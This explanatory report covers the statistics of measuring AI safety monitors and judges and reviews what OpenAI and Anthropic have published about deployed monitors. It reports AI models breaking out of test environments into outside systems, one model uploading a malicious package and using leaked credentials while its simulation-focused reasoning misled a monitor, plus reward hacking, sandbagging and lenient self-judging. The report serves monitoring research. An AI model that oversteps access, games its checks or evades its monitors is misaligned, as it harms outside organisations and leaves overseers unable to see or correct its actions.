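*Catching One in Five* describes an adjudication of this kind for an agent that takes food and drink orders. Reviewers raised 147 suspected issues. A second checker, instructed to refute each one, confirmed 85, explicitly refuted 22, and did neither for the other 40. Counting all 147 as defects would have inflated the total by 73%.

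### Verification bias

Reviewers usually check flagged transcripts carefully and unflagged ones little or not at all. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias", and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the bias with an imaginary cancer screening program. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5.

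Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But the 5 missed cancers came from a tenth of the patients with normal scans. The correction applies each group's cancer rate to the whole group:

- Abnormal scans: 50 ÷ 75 × 100, or about 67 cancers.
- Normal scans: 5 ÷ 40 × 400, or 50 cancers.

The corrected recall is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%. The correction uses the same sampling weights as a stratified audit, although nobody designed this sample. It works only if the decision to do a biopsy depended on the scan result alone. A developer with several monitors can apply the method to each combination of the monitors' verdicts, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does for three screening tests.

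The correction becomes erratic when there are few missed cases. The corrected recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers, and 87% if they had found 1. Cronin and Vickers also reanalyzed a published study of a cervical cancer test that had reported a corrected recall of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In their simulations of 5,000 patients with 10% verified, 95% intervals for the corrected AUROC contained the true value only 77% of the time.

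Precision is less affected because it depends only on the flagged cases. In the screening example, 50 of the 75 flagged patients who had a biopsy had cancer, so precision is 67%, provided that the 25 who skipped the biopsy had cancer as often as the others.

A subtler version, differential verification, occurs when the two groups get different checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray test, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74. In the running example, suppose experts examine the monitor's flags and correctly confirm 500 cases, while a quick check of the unflagged traffic finds only 100 of the 500 that the monitor missed. Even if the quick check produced no false positives, recall would appear to be 83% instead of 50%.

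### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

An AI judge can label every flag at little cost, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct it. The previous section applied the method to a monitor's flag rate. Here the judge labels all the flags, people label a random sample of them, and the estimate is

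**p̂ = judge's confirmation rate in all flags − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)**

Suppose a judge in the running example confirms 90% of real cases and 1% of false alarms. It confirms 545 of the 10,000 flags, or 5.45%. In a random sample of 500 flags, the judge confirms 27 and people confirm 24, so the judge's rate in the sample is 0.6 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 5.45% gives a corrected estimate of 4.85%.

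The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the human labels are correct. But a bad judge can increase its variance. A tuned version, often called PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, which is close to zero if the judge's labels tell us little about the human ones. With unlimited judge labels and the best weight, the number of human labels needed falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives this as

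**ρ² = (a − b)² × p(1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − r)]**

where r is the judge's confirmation rate. The table shows how many human labels each version needs for the same accuracy as human labels alone, using the judge from the example.

| True precision | Plain version | Tuned version, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 times as many | 0.20 times |
| 5% | 0.30 times | 0.27 times |
| 1% | 1.1 times | 0.58 times |
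| 0.1% | 10 times | 0.93 times |
| 0.05% | 19 times | 0.96 times |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row, but it reduces the number of human labels needed by 73% at a precision of 5% and by only 4% at 0.05%. At the lower precision, nearly all of its confirmations are mistakes, so they are little help in finding the real cases.

Two extensions put the human labels where they correct the most. A stratified form, from Fisch and colleagues in 2024, divides the flags into groups and corrects the judge separately in each one. An active form, from Zrnic and Candès in the same year, gives flags a higher chance of human review when the judge is likely to be wrong about them. Each correction then carries its sampling weight w, as in importance sampling:

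**p̂ = [sum of judge labels over all N flags + sum of wᵢ × (human label − judge label) over reviewed flags] ÷ N**

In the running example, the simplest strata are the 545 flags that the judge confirms and the 9,455 that it rejects. With 500 human labels, the best split is about 116 confirmed flags and 384 rejected ones. The standard error falls to 0.40 points, compared with 0.51 for the tuned version and 0.97 for human labels alone. But the 384 rejected flags would contain only about two real cases on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. If they contained none, the estimate would be about 4.5% and its interval would be too narrow.

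### When the human sample contains few real cases

The tuned version has to estimate its weight from the human labels, which is hard when hardly any of them are real cases. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact variance of a version that chooses the weight using one half of the labels, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. If the judge's labels correlate too weakly with the human labels for the sample size, the method does worse than using human labels alone.

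For the judge in the example, their formula gives a break-even point of about 70 human labels at a precision of 5%, and about 4,400 at 0.05%. In both cases, the judge helps only once the sample is large enough to contain two to four real cases on average. With 500 labels at a precision of 0.05%, using the judge would increase the variance by about 31%.

About 77% of such samples would contain no real cases. If the same labels set the weight and produce the estimate, the weight is then zero, and the method gives a precision of zero with a standard error of zero, the same false certainty as the Wald interval. Reusing the labels also makes the intervals unreliable in milder cases. Mani and colleagues tested the unsplit method on protein structure data, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, its 95% intervals covered the true value only 87% of the time.

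Published experiments have tested these methods on much more common outcomes. Chen and colleagues used human votes on which of two chatbots had answered better, with win rates near 50%. They treated a tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, as the human sample. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. In some comparisons, intervals from the AI judges' uncorrected labels never contained the true win rate. However, counting the 41 to 49 human votes alone gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so adding the judges' labels does not seem to have narrowed it.

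Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on votes from the same website. None of the seven judges they tested made the Rogan-Gladen correction more accurate than counting the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Their condition for the correction to help becomes very strict when cases are rare. A judge that is right 95% of the time about both real and false flags improves on the count only if precision is above 6.3%. With 99% accuracy, precision must be above about 1%, and with 99.9%, above about 0.1%.

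*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* tries to stabilize the estimate by restricting the judge's error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and restricting the error rates separately in each group reduced the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce. A wrong range biases the estimate, and for rare failures that bias comes mainly from the range for the rate of wrong confirmations.

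A developer who measures a judge's error rates on one model's transcripts and reuses them for another model can also reach the wrong conclusion. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarizes a judge by a minus b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. Sharing error rates between the two models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing error rates between them.

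### A judge that repeats the monitor's mistakes

If the judge and the monitor use the same underlying model, they may misclassify the same transcripts. Suppose the judge confirms a fifth of the false alarms in the running example. It would confirm 1,900 of them along with the 500 real cases, and the measured precision would be 24% instead of 5%. The judge might also miss the same cases as the monitor, which would inflate measured recall too.

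Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence for this worry in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions, either in a fresh conversation or right after the model had taken the action itself. Models were more lenient toward their own actions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files if it had just made the change itself. When models rated the correctness of their own code, AUROC fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.89 in the same reply as the code. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the effect.

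Those experiments tested models judging their own actions, not a judge checking a monitor's verdicts. A judge that reads each transcript in a fresh conversation should avoid most of this bias. It could still share the monitor's blind spots, because both had the same training.

Using a judge from another company makes shared errors less likely, but agreement between two judges is easy to overrate. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared judges from Anthropic and OpenAI on 250 chatbot responses. The judges agreed on whether a response gave harmful help in 95.2% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.67. When positives are rare, most of the agreement between two judges is on negatives. Two judges that each confirmed a random 1% of transcripts would agree about 98% of the time.

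Human labels quickly expose false alarms that the monitor and the judge share. Of the 2,400 flags that the judge confirms in the example, only 21% are real, so a person who read 50 of them would expect to find about 10 real cases. Shared misses are much harder to find because they are among millions of transcripts that neither system flagged. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which uses an AI judge to estimate how often models produce rare harmful outputs, warns that a strong misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways the judge doesn't detect. Labeling errors can also enter before deployment. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* used several language models to help label its monitors' training and test data.

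A judge's instructions can cause errors that neither a better model nor a second judge with the same instructions would fix. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described faults in confirming orders or tracking the cart. The judge scored 113 of those 114 as problems with the brand's voice. None of the notes affected the automated check that decided whether a conversation had failed.

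### Transcripts that reviewers cannot settle

All these corrections assume that each transcript has a true label that a careful enough reviewer could find. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this assumption often fails for intentional misalignment, meaning that a model knowingly acts against its developer's rules. In their view, whether a transcript shows intentional misalignment depends on the model that produced it as well as on the transcript itself. The same wrong answer on a test of dangerous abilities could be deliberate underperformance by one model and an honest mistake by another.

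For example, an agent might pass unchecked input to a database function, which creates a security hole. If the agent writes in its reasoning that this is a great opportunity to escape, it is clearly misbehaving. Without that sentence, the same actions could be a programming error. This ambiguity also makes such monitors hard to stress-test. Testers who try to evade the monitor will start by removing the incriminating reasoning, which leaves an ambiguous transcript instead of a clear miss.

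The researchers ran into this problem when they used Claude Sonnet 4 as a monitor on about 3,000 transcripts, a mix of agent runs and ordinary chats that included 26 known cases of agents cheating on their tasks. At a threshold meant to flag about 1%, they reviewed 25 flags by hand and judged 6 to be real, 5 false and 14 ambiguous. Precision is therefore 24% if none of the ambiguous flags count and 80% if all of them do. Accounting for the small sample widens this range to 11% to 91%, from the bottom of the Wilson interval for 24% to the top of the one for 80%. Labelling more flags would narrow each interval but leave the gap between 24% and 80%. Dropping the ambiguous flags would give a precision of 55% (6 of 11) but hide the disagreement over them.

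One response is to label behavior instead of intent. Reviewers can usually establish whether an agent deleted files nobody asked it to delete, or edited the code that grades its work. *Misalignment classifiers* itself suggests a monitor for dangerous actions, whose output testers could check against what happened in a simulation. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives a different reason to focus on behavior. It argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to convince people who can't see what is harmful about the action itself.

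A narrower definition makes the label more reliable but changes what precision measures. If 500 of the running example's flags show an agent creating a security hole, and the agent did so knowingly in 50 of them, precision is 5% for creating security holes and 0.5% for creating them knowingly. The 5% figure is enough for a team that wants to fix security holes, but a team that wants to know whether its model is trying to escape needs the 0.5% figure. That figure may be impossible to get from the transcripts, because they may not show whether the agent acted knowingly.

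*Misalignment classifiers* also suggests counting only cases that a panel of ten experts unanimously considers clear. That would protect against mistaken confirmations but also discard many real cases. If each expert independently recognized 90% of the real cases, all ten would agree on only about 35%. The method therefore suits misbehavior so obvious that nearly every expert would recognize it. For subtler misbehavior, a developer can publish its definition of misbehavior and report the ambiguous flags separately, so that readers can calculate precision with and without them.

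## What developers have reported about deployed monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have published counts from monitors that ran on real activity, but they usually don't say how many flags people read and how many of those they confirmed. The table covers four systems reported in 2026. A dash means the published summaries give no number.

| System | Volume | Flagged | Read by people | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
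| OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents | tens of millions of trajectories | about 1,000 at moderate severity, none at the highest | about 1,000 sent for review | — |
| Anthropic's check of contractors' conversations | 133 million exchanges | 1,197 transcripts | 92 | none clearly concerning |
| Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models | 481 million transcripts | 9.2 million at the first stage | — | 4 incidents |
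| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ | — | 0.05% of traffic | — | — |

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring the coding agents that its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a language model that read each agent's reasoning and actions. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many from internal testing. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for rarer and more serious behavior such as coherent scheming.

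The flag rate was about 1 in 20,000 if "tens of millions" means 20 million, and 1 in 90,000 if it means 90 million. Precision depends on how many alerts came from tests and how many of the remaining alerts reviewers confirmed. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests and reviewers confirmed 100 of the other 400. Precision on real activity would be 25%. Counting the tests as real cases would raise the figure to 70%, and counting them only in the total number of alerts would lower it to 10%.

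The alerts give an upper bound on how common moderate misbehavior is, because the base rate is at most the flag rate divided by recall. In OpenAI's later test on 21 real cases, recall was about 98%. If recall was similar here and the monitor covered 20 million trajectories, at most about 1 in 20,000 contained misbehavior of this severity.

At the highest severity there were no flags, so there is no precision to estimate. But the absence of flags still limits the number of cases. If M cases occurred and the monitor had an independent chance t of flagging each one, the chance that it flagged none is (1 − t)^M. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives the largest plausible number of cases:

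**M = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − t)**

| Recall | Most cases consistent with no flags |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

These limits apply to all the monitored traffic, regardless of volume. With 50% recall, four cases in 20 million trajectories would be a base rate of 1 in 5 million. Even a mediocre monitor would therefore give good evidence that scheming is very rare, as long as its misses are independent. The evidence is much weaker if scheming agents hide well enough to bring recall close to zero, as the best attack strategy did in Anthropic's tests. It is also weaker if the same thing hides every case.

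IT Brief UK also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with some that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Treating the employees as a second monitor, as in capture-recapture, gives an estimated recall of 100%. The lower end of the Wilson interval would be 72% if employees had made 10 reports and 96% if they had made 100. Neither figure accounts for GovAI's objection that employees may notice only obvious misbehavior.

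A monitor also misses any misbehavior in traffic it doesn't cover. OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups. If misbehavior were a thousand times as common in the unmonitored traffic as in the monitored traffic, about half of all cases would be in the unmonitored 0.1%.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test of the system by one person from METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent three weeks studying what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. With access to the company's code and the monitor's prompts, they found new vulnerabilities. They examined the system as it stood on July 21, before changes that OpenAI was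 already making. If an agent could exploit such a vulnerability to avoid the monitor, its misbehavior would not appear in the count of alerts.

### Anthropic's check of contractor conversations

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, a faulty setting switched off both the classifiers and logging on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had no records of flags to review, so it had to return to the raw transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives these figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

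For the retrospective check, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 on every message a person had sent, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. Staff then read some of the flagged transcripts.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | none reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

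Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although they did find a handful of conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

If staff judged all 62 transcripts in the last group correctly, precision for that group is exactly zero. But by the rule of three, up to 4.8% (3 ÷ 62) of such flags on similar traffic could be real misuse, or nearly 50 in every 1,000.

The result also depends on what counts as "clearly concerning". If five of the 62 were potentially dual-use and Anthropic had counted them as misuse, precision would be 8%, with a Wilson interval from 3.5% to 17.5%.

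More real cases could be among the flags that Anthropic set aside. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that before April 2026, one of the vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, for example as a red-teamer. That person's transcripts might have looked like part of a red-teaming exercise. Anthropic read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts and found nothing concerning, but as many as 34 of the 378 could still be real cases. The reported reading sets no limit on the number of real cases among the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams.

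The published counts are not enough to calculate recall. The formula for missed cases allows up to four real cases among conversations outside Anthropic's own teams and the red-teaming exercises if recall was 50%, and up to 28 if it was 10%. Claude Sonnet 5 checked what people had asked, so someone who split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions might have escaped detection.

Even the flag rate is uncertain, because volume is counted in exchanges and flags are counted in transcripts. If each transcript contained one exchange, the check flagged about 1 in 111,000 transcripts. If transcripts averaged ten exchanges, it flagged about 1 in 11,000.

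Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also said that finding the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. The classifier was not running on these platforms for eleven months, so it would have caught nothing there even with perfect recall.

### The search through 481 million transcripts

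In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. In each case, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left a connection open.

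The review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent searched for these transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. The scan did not include that incident's transcript, so a more accurate classifier would also have missed it.

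Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other sources for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

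The four incidents included seven evaluation runs, because one involved four runs against the same target. If each run is one transcript, the first stage's precision for incidents this severe was 7 in 9.2 million, or about 1 in 1.3 million. A person who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 770,000 hours to read them all, but such low precision is acceptable when a model reads the flags next. The second stage's precision depends on how many transcripts Claude flagged and how many of those flags human reviewers confirmed. The published summary gives neither number.

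Looking for signs of internet access is also different from looking for misbehavior. An agent that looks up a programming manual online leaves a web address in its transcript without doing anything wrong, and a transcript can contain a web address even if the agent never had a connection. An agent can deliberately underperform on a test, or edit the code that grades its work, without going online. The first stage would discard that transcript unless it contained a web address for some other reason.

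The choice of target makes sense for break-ins to outside systems, because an agent can hardly commit one over the internet without leaving a trace of the connection. The search is therefore reasonable evidence that such break-ins were rare, but it provides little evidence about misbehavior that needs no internet access.

Finding all four known incidents gives a recall of 100%, with a Wilson interval from 51% to 100%. That interval is probably too favorable, because Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it designed the search. Similar incidents nobody has noticed may leave different traces.

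The base rate depends heavily on which transcripts are in the denominator:

| Transcripts searched | Known bad runs | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 481 million in the wider search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The base rate is about 2,900 times higher in the narrower group. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner, so 1 in 69 million would be a very misleading forecast for the next evaluation of that kind. That rate also does not apply to conversations with ordinary users, who seldom ask Claude to attack anything.

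The number of cases also depends on how severe an incident has to be to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that the company considers much less severe than the four incidents. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. If some of these cases were among the 481 million transcripts, counting them would raise the base rate and could raise the precision of the same flags.

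In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic noticed the unintended internet access only after events at OpenAI prompted a review, and doubts that routine monitoring would reveal serious misbehavior. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If that sample had been 1% of transcripts, it would have had about a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs.

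### Refusal rates and automatic labels

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, blocks attempts to get dangerous information from a chatbot. It is a two-stage cascade that refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

That figure is a flag rate, so it includes correct refusals as well as mistakes. At that rate, the system would refuse about 5,000 of 10 million exchanges, whether 5 or 4,500 of the refused exchanges were real attempts at misuse. As in the section on planted cases, precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate.

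| Share of exchanges that are real misuse | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

The refusal rate puts an upper limit on the false positive rate, so the system refuses at most about 1 harmless exchange in 2,000. This figure helps in judging how much the system inconveniences legitimate users.

Recall is also unknown. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single attack got answers to all eight target questions that were comparable in detail to an unprotected model's. This is good evidence that no attack works on everything. But an attack that succeeded on seven questions would not have counted, so the result doesn't show what share of harmful exchanges the system blocks.

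OpenAI has published estimates of base rates. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took conversations representative of an earlier model's traffic, had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final response to each, and labelled the responses automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% would comply with its harassment policy, so about 1 response in 2,100 would break it. The estimate excludes the effect of other safeguards that could block a response.

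The accuracy of that estimate depends on the automatic labels. If the labeller wrongly marked 0.01% of harmless responses as violations, about a fifth of the apparent violations would be mistakes. If it wrongly marked 0.047%, there might be no real violations. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check whether a new model is much worse than its predecessor. The labeller's mistakes matter less for that purpose if they are equally common for both models, because they then add about the same amount to both rates.

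### Where real traffic and planted cases disagree

Evidence from real activity agrees with tests on planted cases when the misbehavior is fairly obvious. OpenAI's monitor caught nearly all of the planted cases and everything employees had reported. Anthropic's wider search found every incident the company already knew about.

The two kinds of evidence conflict over the incident that most concerns Anthropic. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Throughout the run, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

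Anthropic tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had reported in July.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions in real time | caught the behavior reliably |
| Classifiers for cyberattacks, from Claude Fable 5 | would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for dangerous autonomous actions, from Claude Code | would have blocked two |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | missed Mythos 5, caught the others |

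The offline monitors missed Mythos 5 because its reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed.

Catching two of three cases is a recall of 67%, with a Wilson interval from 21% to 94%. In April, an earlier Anthropic monitor caught 96% or 97% of planted conversations in some tests. The difference could be partly chance, because a monitor with 97% recall would miss at least one of three independent cases about 9% of the time. The reason for the miss is more worrying than the low recall, because if a model's mistaken or biased reasoning also misleads the monitor, the monitor could miss similar cases repeatedly. Planted cases in which the model openly states a harmful plan would not reveal this weakness.

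Developers can use real incidents to make better planted cases. Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The scenario was built to provoke the behavior, so these percentages are not base rates for ordinary use. But 100 runs with Mythos 5 would produce about 80 harmful transcripts, enough to measure a monitor's recall on this kind of case to within about 11 percentage points. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

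A disagreement can also come from the reference labels. In one of OpenAI's tests for scheming, a monitor appeared to perform worse on GPT-5.4 Thinking than on GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI reviewed the errors by hand and found that the monitor often flagged behavior as generally suspicious when the test's grader counted only a more specific failure. Those flags were scored as false alarms, although a reviewer with a broader definition might have confirmed them. The test also contained few positive cases, which made the monitor's measured recall uncertain.

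Reviewers of real flags make mistakes too. In some cases, Anthropic's staff dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These warnings were about environments rather than transcripts, but reviewers who made the same mistake with transcripts could dismiss a few real cases of misbehavior and wrongly report none.

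*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. The review, written for METR, was relatively brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither.

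They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards such as monitoring. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, outsiders who rely on the published recall figures will underestimate how many cases the monitors could have missed.
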